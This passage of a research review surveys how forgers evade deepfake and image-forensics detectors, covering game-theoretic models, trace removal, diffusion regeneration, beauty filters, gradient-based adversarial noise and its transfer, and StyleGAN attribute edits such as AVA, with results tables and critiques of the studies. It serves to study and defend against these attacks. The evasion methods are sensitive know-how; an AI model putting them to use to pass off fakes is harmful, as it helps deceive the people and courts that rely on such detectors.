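An analyst can choose 100 measurements from 400 in about 10⁹⁶ ways, but a forger can evade most of these subsets without knowing which one the analyst chose. Shifting every measurement by about 0.3 standard deviations evades detection by about half of the subsets. The average of a random 100 then varies with a standard deviation of about 0.087, so a further shift of 0.17 would evade about 98 percent of them. This makes the total shift nearly 60 percent larger and the squared distortion about two and a half times as large. Secrecy therefore forces the forger to add more distortion, but it doesn't prevent the attack if the forger can tolerate that distortion.

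Chen and colleagues also considered combining all the measurements with random weights. Selecting a subset gave a better balance between security and accuracy, and the analyst has to calculate only the selected measurements. Their model gives the forger an advantage by allowing direct changes to the measurements, even when no real image would have the resulting values.

The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the conjecture, that each new kind of measurement tends to make attacks harder. None of these experiments measured the difficulty over a long series of added detectors, so it is still unknown whether it rises steadily. For deepfake detectors, the added difficulty depends largely on how often an attack on one network also works on others.

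### Where changes of content strain the models

A semantic attack, which evades a detector by changing what the picture shows, fits these games poorly, partly because of how they limit distortion. Suppose adding a smile changes 5 percent of a portrait's pixels by a typical 40 grey levels. The PSNR is about 29 decibels, worse than for many of the attacks on traces. Erasing a small envelope from a minister's hand might change 0.1 percent of the pixels by 100 grey levels, for a PSNR of about 38 decibels. By this measure the smile is the larger change, although erasing the envelope would ruin the forgery.

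Measuring distortion by lost meaning instead of changed pixels would not fully solve the problem. Barni and Tondi's main results rely on a distortion measure that is summed over separate symbols, and the meaning of a picture is not a sum over its pixels. If a generator produces the smiling face directly, there may also be no earlier picture to compare it with.

The games also assume that the analyst knows the authentic source or has representative examples of it. But portraits come from many sources, including passport offices, studios and phones, and people smile more in some than in others. If the analyst's examples are mostly neutral faces, there are few authentic smiling faces to compare a smiling fake with. More pixels won't help much, because a portrait with millions of pixels for measuring noise still shows only one expression, so the length of the sequence for statistics about expressions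 is the number of portraits.

The payoffs leave out meaning as well. Khodabakhsh and Akhtar (2021), in *Unknown Presentation Attack Detection Against Rational Attackers*, applied game theory to deepfakes and other attacks on face recognition. An attacker who can choose among several methods receives, for method i,

uᵢ = r(1 − pᵢ) − c_f · pᵢ − cᵢ,

where r is the reward for success, pᵢ the probability of detection, c_f the cost of getting caught and cᵢ the cost of the method. They treat r as the same for every method and set cᵢ to zero, so the attacker simply picks the method that the detector catches least often.

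The analyst should therefore raise the lowest detection rate, even at some expense to the average. A detector that catches three kinds of fake 99, 95 and 40 percent of the time has a higher average than one that catches each kind 75 percent of the time, but a rational attacker would use only the third kind. Khodabakhsh and Akhtar estimate the lowest rate for unknown methods by leaving each known method out of training in turn and testing the detector on it.

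A semantic attack can change the attacker's reward as well as the detection rate. Suppose an attacker gains 10 from a successful forgery and loses 2 if caught, and adding a smile lowers the probability of detection from 80 to 20 percent. For someone who only needs a profile picture, the smile raises the expected payoff from 0.4 to 7.6. For someone faking a bribe, the smile might make the scene look like a friendly greeting and reduce the reward to 1. The expected payoff is then 0.4, the same as without the smile, even though the forgery evades the detector as often as the profile picture does.

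## Pixel-level attacks on deepfake detectors

Most published attacks on deepfake detectors change pixel values but keep the depicted scene, as the attacks on detectors of resizing and JPEG compression did. Some remove the traces that a generator leaves, and others add faint noise calculated to mislead a neural network. Ordinary photo editing can also fool a detector, even if the person editing knows nothing about the detector.

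### Removing a generator's traces

In 2010, Cao and colleagues could hide contrast changes because they knew exactly how these changes affect an image's histogram. The traces left by an image generator are harder to describe, so attackers train a GAN to alter synthetic images after generation so that they resemble photographs. Kim and colleagues used a similar method to hide median filtering. An attacker who has the forensic detector can also train the GAN to fool it.

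Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) point out in *RAID* that pixel-level attacks usually target a single detector and the traces left by GANs. This limits their use against detectors of images from diffusion models, which are now more common.

Other attacks reconstruct or degrade the picture. *Realism to Deception* (Saeed, Ul Haq and Malik, 2025) describes two of them. FakePolisher (2020) passes a synthetic image through a learned reconstruction step that suppresses the GAN's traces. StatAttack (2023) applies natural-looking degradations chosen to make fake images statistically similar to real ones. StatAttack comes close to meeting Böhme and Kirchner's criterion for a reliable attack, but only for the features it measures.

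A diffusion model can also regenerate a finished picture. In Tailanián, Gardella and colleagues' *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023), the attack adds noise to a forged photograph x₀, giving

x = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · n,

where n is random noise and a falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise grows. The model then removes the noise step by step. If pixel values run from −1 to 1 and a is 0.99, the noise has a standard deviation of about 13 grey levels, enough to drown a trace of one or two. The model has learned from untouched photographs, so it fills in fine detail of the kind that they contain. More noise hides the traces better but loses more of the picture. A second version of the attack therefore steers each step back towards the forged photograph.

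Tailanián and colleagues tested both versions on photographs with edited regions. The detectors had to mark the edited region, and the score was the area of overlap between the marked and true regions, divided by the total area the two cover. The table gives the scores of TruFor, one of the stronger detectors in the test.

| Image collection | No attack | Ordinary denoising | Regeneration | Steered regeneration |
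|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korus | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| FAU | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| COVERAGE | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Regeneration hid the edits better than an ordinary denoising filter in all three collections, though only slightly in FAU. In COVERAGE, TruFor kept nearly two thirds of its original score.

These detectors look for a region whose traces differ from those in the rest of the picture. Regenerating the whole picture removes that difference by giving every region a similar history. But a deepfake detector tests whether a generator made the picture, and regeneration could add evidence that one did. The detector DRCT is trained on pictures reconstructed by diffusion models because the reconstructions contain detectable traces. A regenerated forgery might therefore look both consistent throughout and synthetic.

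However, Saeed and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Ivanovska and Štruc in which a single steered denoising step markedly lowered deepfake detection rates without visibly changing the image. Whether regenerating an image helps a forger probably depends on whether the detector has learned the traces of the model used to regenerate it.

### Beauty filters and advice from the web

People often smooth skin or sharpen a face before posting a picture. Saeed and colleagues tested whether this kind of editing helps deepfakes evade detectors. They edited three collections of face videos with six methods, ranging from simple blurring to a neural network that restores damaged faces, and ran six detectors on the results.

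After light blurring, the detectors classified 36 to 53 percent of the fakes as real, depending on the detector and collection. After skin softening followed by face restoration, they classified 71 to 87 percent as real. These figures include fakes that the detectors would have missed anyway, so they overstate the effect of the filters.

In FaceForensics++, one of the collections, the blurring typically changed pixel values by only about two grey levels, and the combination of softening and restoration changed them by about four. In some pictures, the restoration network also visibly altered the person's apparent age, skin texture or facial symmetry. These pictures no longer meet the semantic constraint, at least for a forger who needs the face to look like a particular person.

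Saeed and colleagues also retrained one detector, Xception, on filtered images from FaceForensics++. The table gives its AUC for three kinds of filtering.

| Training | Edge-preserving smoothing | Skin softening | Softening and restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Retrained on edge-preserving smoothing | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Retrained on skin softening | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.23 |
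| Retrained on softening and restoration | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

Retraining worked well against the filter used in training and helped against weaker filters, but it hardly helped against stronger ones. A detector retrained on mildly smoothed faces would therefore still miss most faces run through a restoration network. Saeed and colleagues did not report how well the retrained detectors handled unfiltered images.

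Li and colleagues' October 2026 benchmark, *WildFakeToolBench*, examines what a forger without technical skills could learn from the web. A language model turned advice from 220 public sources into 156 small image-processing programs, without any feedback from a detector. The programs adjust colours, resize pictures, repair details or imitate a camera or scanner. The table gives the share of initially detected fakes that evaded each detector.

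| Detector | Fakes initially detected, out of 105 | Best program | Average program |
|---|---|---|---|
| FakeVLM | 101 | 46% | 3% |
| SIDA-13B | 99 | 25% | 5% |
| FakeShield | 64 | 47% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 72 | 67% | 22% |
| CommForensics | 48 | 96% | 22% |
| AIDE | 85 | 100% | 23% |

Each program had five attempts per picture, so the success rate for a single attempt could be as low as a fifth of the rate for all five. The most successful program also differed between detectors. A program that simulated printing and scanning fooled SIDA-13B on 25 percent of the fakes but FakeVLM on only 4 percent. A forger who picks a program at random and submits one picture will therefore usually fail.

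A forger who can keep trying is much more likely to evade a detector. Li and colleagues allowed any combination of eight programs, with up to 1,275 versions of each picture. For each detector, more than 80 percent of the pictures had at least one version that evaded it. They had chosen the eight programs for their success on the same pictures, so the rate might be lower on new ones. Using more programs on one picture didn't always help. Against SIDA-13B, the best sequence used three programs, and longer sequences did worse. The main danger is that a forger can submit many versions and see each verdict. A detection service could make this harder by limiting repeated submissions.

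### Calculating noise from a detector's gradient

An attacker with full access to a detector can calculate the most damaging change to an image. If f(x) is the detector's score for image x, with higher scores meaning "fake", the attacker looks for a change δ that minimises

f(x + δ), with no pixel value changing by more than ε.

The attacker uses the gradient of f to change every pixel value slightly in the direction that lowers the score, then recalculates the gradient and repeats. The resulting adversarial noise looks random to a viewer, but each part of it helps lower the score.

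Many tiny changes to an image can add up to a large change in a detector's score. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. If changing any one of them by one grey level moves the score by 0.0001, changing all of them, each in the right direction, moves it by about 15. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by only 0.04. A detector that tolerates random noise can therefore still be vulnerable to deliberate changes.

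In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, Carlini and Farid (2020) used this kind of noise against CNNSpot. CNNSpot was trained on images from one GAN but also recognised images from ten other generators, even after blurring or JPEG compression. With full access to the detector, they fooled it on half of the fakes by changing 1 percent of the pixels by one grey level, and on 90 percent of the fakes by changing 4 percent of the pixels. To make it misclassify half of the real photographs as fake, they had to change nearly 7 percent of the pixels.

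When Carlini and Farid could change every pixel by one grey level, the detector's AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.0005. The detector almost always scored the attacked fakes as more authentic than real photographs. An analyst could therefore also flag images that score as suspiciously authentic, as with forged camera colour patterns. But a forger can avoid this by changing the picture only enough to pass, as another version of Carlini and Farid's attack does.

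Carlini and Farid also tested an attacker who has no access to the detector. They trained a simpler surrogate detector, with an AUC of only 0.85, and used it to calculate the adversarial noise. That noise reduced CNNSpot's AUC from 0.96 to 0.22. Both networks were trained on images from the same GAN, which probably helped the attack transfer. In another experiment, they changed the generator's latent code instead of the finished image's pixels.

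Carlini and Farid then averaged the noise from 2,000 attacked images and found a regular pattern that lined up with the eight-by-eight blocks of JPEG compression. They suspected that the detector had learned a JPEG trace in its training data, but did not confirm this. In the older contests, analysts would have tried to build a detector for the pattern. It is unclear whether that would work here, because an average over 2,000 images can reveal structure too faint to find in a single image.

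### Transfer to unfamiliar detectors

Eddoubi and colleagues built RAID, a collection of 216,000 attacked images, to test detectors against noise that the detectors' developers did not make. They started with 4,800 real photographs and 19,200 synthetic images from four generators. They calculated the noise to fool seven detectors, some built on CLIP and others on conventional image networks. Several of the published detectors performed poorly even on unattacked images, so the researchers retrained four of them first.

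Direct attacks on each detector, with changes of up to 16 grey levels, reduced every AUC to 0.05 or less. The noise made for each detector was then tested on the other six, and no detector's noise worked against all of them. Noise made for one CLIP-based detector reduced the AUC of the other CLIP-based detectors to 0.20 or less, but left two of the conventional networks at 0.93 or above. Noise made for either of those two networks reduced the other's AUC to 0.06 or less, but barely affected two of the CLIP-based detectors.

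An attacker can get around this by calculating the noise against several detectors at once. Noise calculated against six of seven detectors reduced the seventh's AUC to between 0.02 and 0.36. The seventh was often closely related to one of the six, so Eddoubi and colleagues also tested nine detectors that were not used to make the noise. For seven of these, AUC fell by only 0.10 to 0.24. It fell much further for the other two, from 0.78 to 0.15 for OmniAID and from 0.93 to 0.34 for DDA.

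Eddoubi and colleagues attacked real photographs as well as fakes, which partly explains these figures. If a detector's scores for real photographs and fakes follow normal curves of equal width, and the fakes average two standard deviations higher, the AUC is 0.92. An attack that lowers the fakes' scores by two standard deviations reduces it to 0.5. If the attack also raises the real photographs' scores by the same amount, the AUC falls to 0.08. Most forgers attack only their own fakes, so they would reduce the AUC less than RAID does.

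The noise in RAID is also fairly strong. If every pixel value changed by the full 16 grey levels, the PSNR would be 24 decibels, compared with 30 to 47 decibels for most of the older attacks. On a common structural similarity scale, where 1 means identical, the attacked images averaged 0.63. Eddoubi and colleagues avoid calling the noise imperceptible. Its strength explains only part of its effect. On a smaller set of images, random noise within the same limits reduced the AUC by 10 to 16 percent, while the calculated noise reduced it by 65 to 87 percent.

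JPEG compression at a quality setting of 75 weakened the attack on the detectors built on CLIP. These detectors lost 87 to 98 percent of their AUC without compression and 45 to 67 percent with it. Compression made almost no difference for the other detectors. A social media site that recompresses uploads would therefore make the attack less effective against CLIP-based detectors, though Eddoubi and colleagues had not designed the noise to survive compression.

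Eddoubi and colleagues also submitted a small sample to two commercial services. Sightengine detected 33 of 50 synthetic images before the attack and none after it, and Hive detected 30 before and 22 after. They recommend using RAID to show that a detector is insecure, but not to show that it is secure, because a detector that passes might still fail against noise made specifically for it.

In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) studied transfer more systematically. They trained 60 detectors, one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of pre-training and five sets of deepfakes. They attacked 2,000 fakes using each detector as the surrogate, then tested the altered fakes on all the other detectors. The attacks changed no pixel value by more than 8 grey levels.

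Mamede and colleagues used two attacks. AutoAttack combines several methods of finding damaging noise. The other, based on earlier work by Carlini and Wagner, looks for noise that still works after small rotations, shifts and changes of size. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate rose when the surrogate and the target shared a feature, with the other features held fixed.

| Shared feature | AutoAttack | Carlini–Wagner attack |
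|---|---|---|
| Same network design | 22 | 13 |
| Same pre-training | 9 | 21 |
| Same deepfakes in training | 3 | 19 |
| Same broad family of networks | 4 | 7 |

The best surrogate therefore depends on the attack. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, it helped most if the surrogate started from the same pre-trained network as the target detector. Developers might keep a detector's network design secret, but many start from the same few pre-trained networks, which anyone can download.

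With a randomly chosen surrogate, AutoAttack fooled the target on only 7 percent of the fakes it had originally caught, and the Carlini–Wagner attack on 20 percent. These averages can greatly understate the target's weakness, because different surrogates may fool it on different fakes. If 30 surrogates each fool it on a different 2 percent of the fakes, their average success rate is 2 percent, but together they fool it on 60 percent.

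Mamede and colleagues counted a fake as successful if noise from any permitted surrogate let it evade the target detector. They excluded surrogates that had the target's network design or were trained on all of its deepfakes. Even so, 64 percent of the fakes succeeded on average. To match that rate, a forger would need to know which version works, for example by submitting them all and seeing the results. Otherwise, the forger's chances are closer to the average for a single surrogate.

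The 60 detectors were not very good even before the attack, with an average AUC of 0.75 on a mixture of deepfakes and 0.63 when the real images came from another collection. The experiment counted only fakes that the target detector had caught before the attack, so fakes it had already missed don't directly inflate the success rates. Stronger detectors might still behave differently.

An attacker may not need a surrogate detector. In *Universal Anti-forensics Attack against Image Forgery Detection via Multi-modal Guidance*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) attacked CLIP, a model that many detectors rely on. CLIP represents images and written descriptions in a common mathematical space. Their attack, ForgeryEraser, adds noise to a fake so that its representation moves closer to descriptions of authentic photographs and further from descriptions of forgeries. Detectors built on CLIP then work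 from the altered representation. The table shows the share of fakes each detector caught before and after the attack, which changed pixel values by up to 8 grey levels.

| Detector | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SIDA, fully synthetic images | 99.5% | 26.5% |
| SIDA, locally edited images | 93.7% | 10.0% |
| AIDE | 96.5% | 14.2% |
| FakeVLM | 99.3% | 37.6% |
| LEGION | 74.7% | 0.5% |
| Effort | 90.8% | 9.4% |
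| Forensics Adapter | 62.5% | 5.6% |

Some of these detectors also explain their verdicts in words, and after the attack they gave plausible reasons why the fakes were authentic. A written explanation therefore isn't an independent check on the verdict, since both can depend on the same altered representation.

Detectors that aren't trained on real and fake images have a similar weakness. Many diffusion models include an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. It usually rebuilds pictures from its own model more accurately than real photographs, so some detectors treat a small reconstruction error as a sign of a fake. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) added noise that makes fakes harder to rebuild. On 300 synthetic and 100 real images, the attack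 substantially reduced the AUC of all three detectors they tested, and the same noise worked on each.

A forger who made the picture with a public model already has the right autoencoder and can attack it directly. The detector has no classifier to retrain, so an analyst would have to measure something else or use an autoencoder on which the noise doesn't work. Demchenko and colleagues found that the noise often transferred between autoencoders.

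### What retraining gains and costs

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, tested eleven forms of adversarial training on five deepfake detectors. Adversarial training adds attacked images to the training data. They trained the detectors on FaceForensics++ and used three kinds of attack, which changed pixel values by up to 9 grey levels. They tested the detectors on attacked images from FaceForensics++ and from Celeb-DF, which contains face swaps made by a different method.

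The table gives the share of attacked images that the detectors misclassified. It compares detectors without adversarial training, detectors trained on a fast one-step attack, and detectors trained on all three attacks calculated from all five detectors.

| Source of the noise | Test images | No adversarial training | One attack | All attacks and surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same detector design | FaceForensics++ | 86% | 32% | 5% |
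| Different design | FaceForensics++ | 69% | 37% | 6% |
| Same detector design | Celeb-DF | 53% | 66% | 57% |
| Different design | Celeb-DF | 56% | 66% | 57% |

The most varied training almost eliminated errors on the familiar collection but did not help on Celeb-DF, where training on the one-step attack made the detectors worse. Serrano and colleagues suggest that the detectors had learned the particular noise in their training images too closely. Even with the best of the eleven methods, the detectors misclassified 49 percent of the Celeb-DF images when the noise came from a different detector design.

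Adversarial training had little effect on performance on unattacked images. With the most varied training, the AUC fell from 0.954 to 0.943 on FaceForensics++ and rose from 0.798 to 0.829 on Celeb-DF. The main drawbacks were therefore that the detector could become more vulnerable on unfamiliar images and that attacking the training data took extra computation.

The Celeb-DF figures include images that the detectors would have misclassified without any attack. If the scores of real and fake images follow normal curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.80 means even a well-chosen threshold misclassifies about 28 percent of images. The attack therefore accounts for only part of the 53 to 56 percent error rate in the untrained case.

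The detectors were also less secure against attacks they had not been trained on. When Serrano and colleagues trained them on two of the attacks and tested them on the third, the detectors misclassified 30 to 40 percent of the attacked images from FaceForensics++ and 56 to 73 percent of those from Celeb-DF.

Even the 5 percent error rate depends on the assumption that attackers keep targeting the old detector, which Barni and colleagues criticised in 2018. Serrano and colleagues calculated all the test noise from the original detectors. Their experiment shows that retraining can neutralise noise already in circulation, but it does not measure how much more effort an attacker would need to produce new noise that works against the retrained detectors.

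### How this compares with the older contests

Noise attacks on deepfake detectors repeat much of the older pattern, but researchers have mostly skipped identifying the new trace these attacks leave. Three groups of analysts each identified a specific property that Stamm and Liu's noise had disturbed, which anyone could then measure and explain to a court. Developers of deepfake detectors usually train a network on attacked images instead. This takes less expertise, but it is hard to know whether the network has learned something general about the attack or only about the training examples.

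The retraining results suggest that a retrained detector often learns the particular examples it was retrained on. Barni and colleagues' retrained JPEG detector recognised ordinary double compression well in mostly unfamiliar images, whereas Serrano and colleagues' retrained detectors lost their advantage on Celeb-DF. The experiments measured different things, but a JPEG detector has an easier task because every JPEG file goes through the same basic steps. Deepfakes come from many generators, and a detector that has not learned a new generator's traces has little ability to detect its deepfakes, even without an attack.

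The newer results also complicate Popescu and Farid's conjecture that more detectors make forgery harder, because attackers can use each newly published detector as a surrogate. In RAID, noise calculated against several detectors fooled families of networks that noise calculated against a single detector had barely affected. Publishing another detector built on CLIP may add little security for analysts and give attackers one more detector to study.

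Carlini and Farid point out that forgers have the advantage in the short term, over hours or days, because they can respond to a detector already in use. Over months or years, analysts can learn the forgers' methods and recheck old pictures with better detectors. That may be soon enough for a historian or a court, but a false picture on social media can do most of its damage within hours.

In all these attacks, the forger tries to get one particular picture past the detector. Carlini and Farid question whether someone creating a fake profile needs to do this. If a detector catches 90 percent of synthetic faces and the results are independent, a forger who keeps uploading different faces will need ten attempts on average to get one through.

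## Editing facial attributes to evade detectors

A forger can upload synthetic faces until a detector happens to miss one. A forger with access to the generator can instead steer it towards faces that the detector will miss. Some of these attacks barely alter the face. Others change its skin tone, hair or expression, and their designers credit these changes with fooling the detector. That claim is hard to confirm, because a generator that changes one attribute also redraws the rest of the picture.

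### Searching a face generator

Many of these attacks use StyleGAN, a GAN that produces realistic portraits. As Carlini and Farid describe it, StyleGAN takes one list of numbers for broad attributes, such as pose, skin colour and hair, and another for small details such as freckles. They left the first list random and used the gradient of the CNNSpot detector's score to find a single setting of the second list that would help any generated face evade the detector. This reduced CNNSpot's AUC from 0.99 to 0.17, so in 83 percent of comparisons an attacked fake scored as more authentic than a real photograph.

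Carlini and Farid changed the latent code, but the attacked faces looked almost the same as the originals, so their attack is closer to a trace attack than to a semantic one.

In *Exploring Adversarial Fake Images on Face Manifold*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) optimized each fake face separately. They trained two detectors, based on EfficientNet and Xception, which caught 97 and 93 percent of ordinary StyleGAN faces, respectively. They then used the detectors' gradients to adjust either the latent code, or the random noise that StyleGAN adds at each stage of generating an image, or both. All three versions reduced detection to 0 percent.

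Most faces evaded the detector after one or two steps, when they had hardly changed. Obvious changes to attributes appeared only after three to five steps, so these changes were mostly a side effect of continuing the search.

A second experiment changed the noise at one stage at a time. Early stages affect features such as beards and hairstyles, while later ones affect colour and texture. The table shows the share of fakes each detector still caught.

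| Stage changed | EfficientNet | Xception |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 93% |
| 1 to 3 | 98–99% | 85–88% |
| 4 | 75% | 57% |
| 5 | 35% | 23% |
| 6 to 8 | 1% | 0% |

Changing recognisable features hardly helped images evade detection, while changing fine texture worked almost every time. However, the later stages, which control texture, work on a finer grid, so the search had many more values to adjust there.

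The attack transferred better from EfficientNet to Xception than in the other direction. Faces made to fool EfficientNet reduced Xception's detection rate from 93 to 50 percent, but faces made to fool Xception reduced EfficientNet's rate only from 97 to 90 percent. When the search used both detectors, each caught at most 0.5 percent of the faces.

The edited faces had an average PSNR of 21.6 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 21 grey levels. They looked natural, even though most of the older trace attacks changed pixels far less. In a study with 100 people, every participant judged the edited faces closer to the originals than faces attacked with pixel noise. The comparison favoured the edited faces, because the noise could change a pixel value by up to 77 grey levels.

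### AVA and its eleven attributes

*AVA* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) limits the search to attributes that people can name. Its attack can start from any deepfake of a face, including a face swap. An encoder network trained on real photographs finds a latent code from which StyleGAN2 can rebuild the face. The attack adjusts this code to keep the rebuilt face close to the original. It also moves the code towards those typical of the generator, because editing an unusual code is more likely to produce an abnormal face.

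The attack then changes only the parts of the code that control chosen attributes. Meng and colleagues selected eleven attributes that should be possible to change while keeping the person recognisable: pale skin, hair colour, hairstyle, an open mouth, lipstick, bushy eyebrows, eyebrow shape, earrings, eye direction, closed eyes and glasses. Another network estimates whether the edited code is plausible, which discourages exaggerated changes such as a mouth that opens too wide.

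An attacker with full access to the detector uses its gradient to find edits that lower the "fake" score. Without that access, the attacker creates many variants, discards those that look implausible or that a face recognition program no longer matches to the same person, and recombines the remaining variants with the lowest "fake" scores. This method requires many submissions to a detector that returns scores as well as verdicts.

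Meng and colleagues tested AVA against six research detectors to which they had full access, using 1,000 StyleGAN faces and 1,000 images from FaceForensics++, a collection of manipulated face videos. Changing only the skin tone evaded Xception on 91 percent of the StyleGAN faces, and changing only the earrings evaded it on 31 percent. The table gives success rates on the StyleGAN faces for several sets of attributes. The "eight local attributes" are all except skin tone, hair colour and hairstyle.

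| Detector | Fakes caught before | Earrings | Open mouth | Eight local attributes | All eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 86% | 31% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| FFD | 94% | 77% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Patch-forensics | 91% | 10% | 17% | 69% | 100% |
| CNNSpot | 90% | 17% | 40% | 99% | 100% |
| Gram-Net | 100% | 10% | 38% | 99% | 100% |
| F3-Net | 100% | 32% | 75% | 97% | 100% |

Three of the six detectors caught fewer than half of the fakes in FaceForensics++ even without an attack, so Meng and colleagues left them out of that part of the test. The other three missed every fake when the attack could change all eleven attributes.

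They also attacked commercial services run by Tencent and Baidu, using only the scores the services returned. AVA succeeded more than 96 percent of the time against both services on both collections. However, Tencent's service had caught only 67 percent of the unedited StyleGAN faces, so a third needed no attack. If the success rate covers all 1,000 faces, AVA still fooled the service on at least 94 percent of those it had caught.

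Three groups of 20 people then judged how the pictures looked. The first group saw 50 pairs, each with an edited deepfake and a real photograph, and could answer that either, both or neither was real. In 10.4 percent of answers they rated only the photograph as real, and in 31.7 percent only the deepfake. More than half of the answers rated both as real. The second group did the same test with unedited deepfakes and also found them hard to identify. The third group compared edited and unedited deepfakes, and chose the edited one as more natural 49.75 percent of the time.

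The edits therefore didn't make the faces look less real, but nobody in the study had to judge whether the edited face still showed the same person. Losing the likeness may not matter for a fake profile, but it does for a forgery meant to discredit a particular politician.

### Training on edited faces

Meng and colleagues also tested whether a detector could learn to resist AVA. They trained one detector normally, a second on images with adversarial noise and a third on images made with AVA. The table gives the share of fakes each detector caught. The "new" attacks are calculated against the retrained detector itself.

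| Test images | Normal training | Trained on noise | Trained on AVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unattacked StyleGAN faces | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Noise made for the normal detector | 0% | 100% | not tested |
| AVA images made for the normal detector | 0% | not tested | 94% |
| New noise | not tested | 91% | not tested |
| New AVA images | not tested | 0% | 0% |

Retraining the detectors on AVA images worked well against old AVA images but failed completely when the attacker adapted, as Barni and colleagues had warned in 2018. The new attack took more steps, which Meng and colleagues considered acceptable, but they did not say how many. They also reported results only for fakes, so it is unclear whether retraining caused more false alarms on real photographs.

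Related work on face recognition suggests that training on attacks can help somewhat. In *StyleAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) designed a faster attack that edits faces through a newer version of StyleGAN, then trained recognition systems on weakened versions of the attack. This training raised accuracy by up to 28.6 percent under the full attack and by up to 46.3 percent under a different attack, DiffPrivate. However, the systems had to match faces to people, not decide whether faces were synthetic.

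### How much re-creation explains

AVA replaces the original deepfake with a StyleGAN2 copy before it edits any attribute. The copy carries StyleGAN2's traces instead of the original's, so a detector might miss it even if the face hasn't changed. Meng and colleagues report no test of unedited copies as a control. They compared three versions of AVA to see which parts mattered, but all three changed the skin tone.

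Reconstructing an image without editing its content can sometimes defeat a detector. The reconstruction step in *FakePolisher* (2020) reduced one detector's accuracy from 89.0 to 16.4 percent.

Ding, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *DiffFace-Edit*, found a similar effect in programs that mark the edited part of a face. They tested the programs on strictly local edits and on edits where the generator had also left faint changes elsewhere, scoring from 0 to 1 how well the marked pixels matched the edited ones. With the faint changes, one program's average score fell from 0.82 to 0.09, and the most accurate program's fell from 0.94 to 0.05. These programs probably depend on a contrast between the edited region and its surroundings, which a real-or-fake detector does not need.

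AVA's results put a rough limit on how much re-creation could have contributed. The search begins with the re-created face and stops when the detector classifies the face as real. Any copy that evades the detector without edits should therefore count as a success for every attribute, including earrings. Editing earrings succeeded on only 10 percent of StyleGAN faces against Gram-Net and Patch-forensics and on 17 percent against CNNSpot, so re-creation alone can't have succeeded much more often than that. The limit is about a third against Xception and F3-Net.

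FFD is the exception, because editing the earrings alone evaded it on 77 percent of the StyleGAN faces, so re-creation could explain most of AVA's success there. On FaceForensics++, the same edit succeeded on 8 to 23 percent of images, depending on the detector.

Re-creating the faces may still have made the later search easier by bringing them closer to the detector's threshold. The commercial tests offer less evidence, because Meng and colleagues did not test one attribute at a time against those services. They did try *FakePolisher*'s reconstruction, which succeeded on fewer than 20 percent of the FaceForensics++ images. This suggests that simple reconstruction was not enough, but StyleGAN2 rebuilds faces very differently.

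In *Counterfactual Explanations for Face Forgery Detection via Adversarial Removal of Artifacts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) also rebuilt deepfakes in StyleGAN and searched for codes that would evade a detector. They divided each code into three parts that mainly affect coarse shape, facial features and colour. The table shows how often changing each part fooled a detector built on EfficientNet.

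| Deepfake collection | Coarse shape | Facial features | Colour | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 24% | 60% | 23% | 92% |
| DFDC | 12% | 41% | 13% | 73% |
| Celeb-DF | 31% | 67% | 31% | 93% |

If the success rates include copies that evaded the detector at the start, the lowest figure in each row gives a similar approximate limit on re-creation. Re-creation alone would then explain at most 12 to 31 percent. This limit may not apply to AVA, because Li and colleagues trained their encoder to preserve deepfake traces, whereas AVA's encoder learned from real photographs.

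They also tested whether an image made to fool one of four detectors would fool the others. On Celeb-DF, it did so 54 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 4 to 33 percent for pixel noise. They concluded that the search removes traces that many detectors rely on. Re-creation could produce the same pattern by replacing the original traces in every image. But on DFDC, the images fooled other detectors only 0.5 to 23 percent of the time, so re-creation did not reliably fool those detectors there.

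*SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019), an earlier attack on face recognition, did include the missing control, because it also tested faces made without a guided search. The goal was to make a recognition system mistake one person for another. Re-created faces succeeded at most 0.23 percent of the time, and faces with an ordinary edit at most 0.31 percent, even when the researchers could choose the best of 17 attributes. With a guided search, the attack succeeded 99 to 100 percent of the time on average.

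The search succeeded less than 1 percent of the time when it could change only how strongly the attribute appeared. The successful version blended the original and edited faces by different amounts at each point in the generator's internal representation.

This control isn't enough for deepfake detectors, because re-creating a face replaces many of the traces they measure, even though it should preserve the identity that a recognition system measures. A study of AVA would need to compare the original deepfakes with unedited copies, copies with ordinary edits and copies with edits found by the search.

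Another possibility is that the search hides adversarial noise inside what looks like an ordinary edit. Shapira and colleagues tested for this with JPEG compression and similar filters, which disturb faint noise but leave a new hairstyle or expression in place. DiffPrivate became much less effective after filtering, so they concluded that it relied partly on hidden noise. Their own attack did not show this drop.

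Meng and colleagues ran a related test. They reduced the number of colours in each picture, applied a light median filter and measured how much the detector's score changed. With a threshold that flagged 5 percent of unattacked deepfakes, the test flagged more than 80 percent of images with adversarial noise but fewer than 40 percent of AVA images, so most AVA images don't seem to depend on fragile noise. They may still evade the detector because the generator re-created the picture. The test can't rule this out, because a filter cannot bring back traces that the generator has replaced.

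### Whether pale skin is a change of content

Lightening someone's skin can change what a portrait shows, for instance by making the person look ill or like a member of a different ethnic group. But a photographer may also lighten a face to correct poor lighting. For Böhme and Kirchner, whether such an edit is a semantic attack or ordinary processing depends on context.

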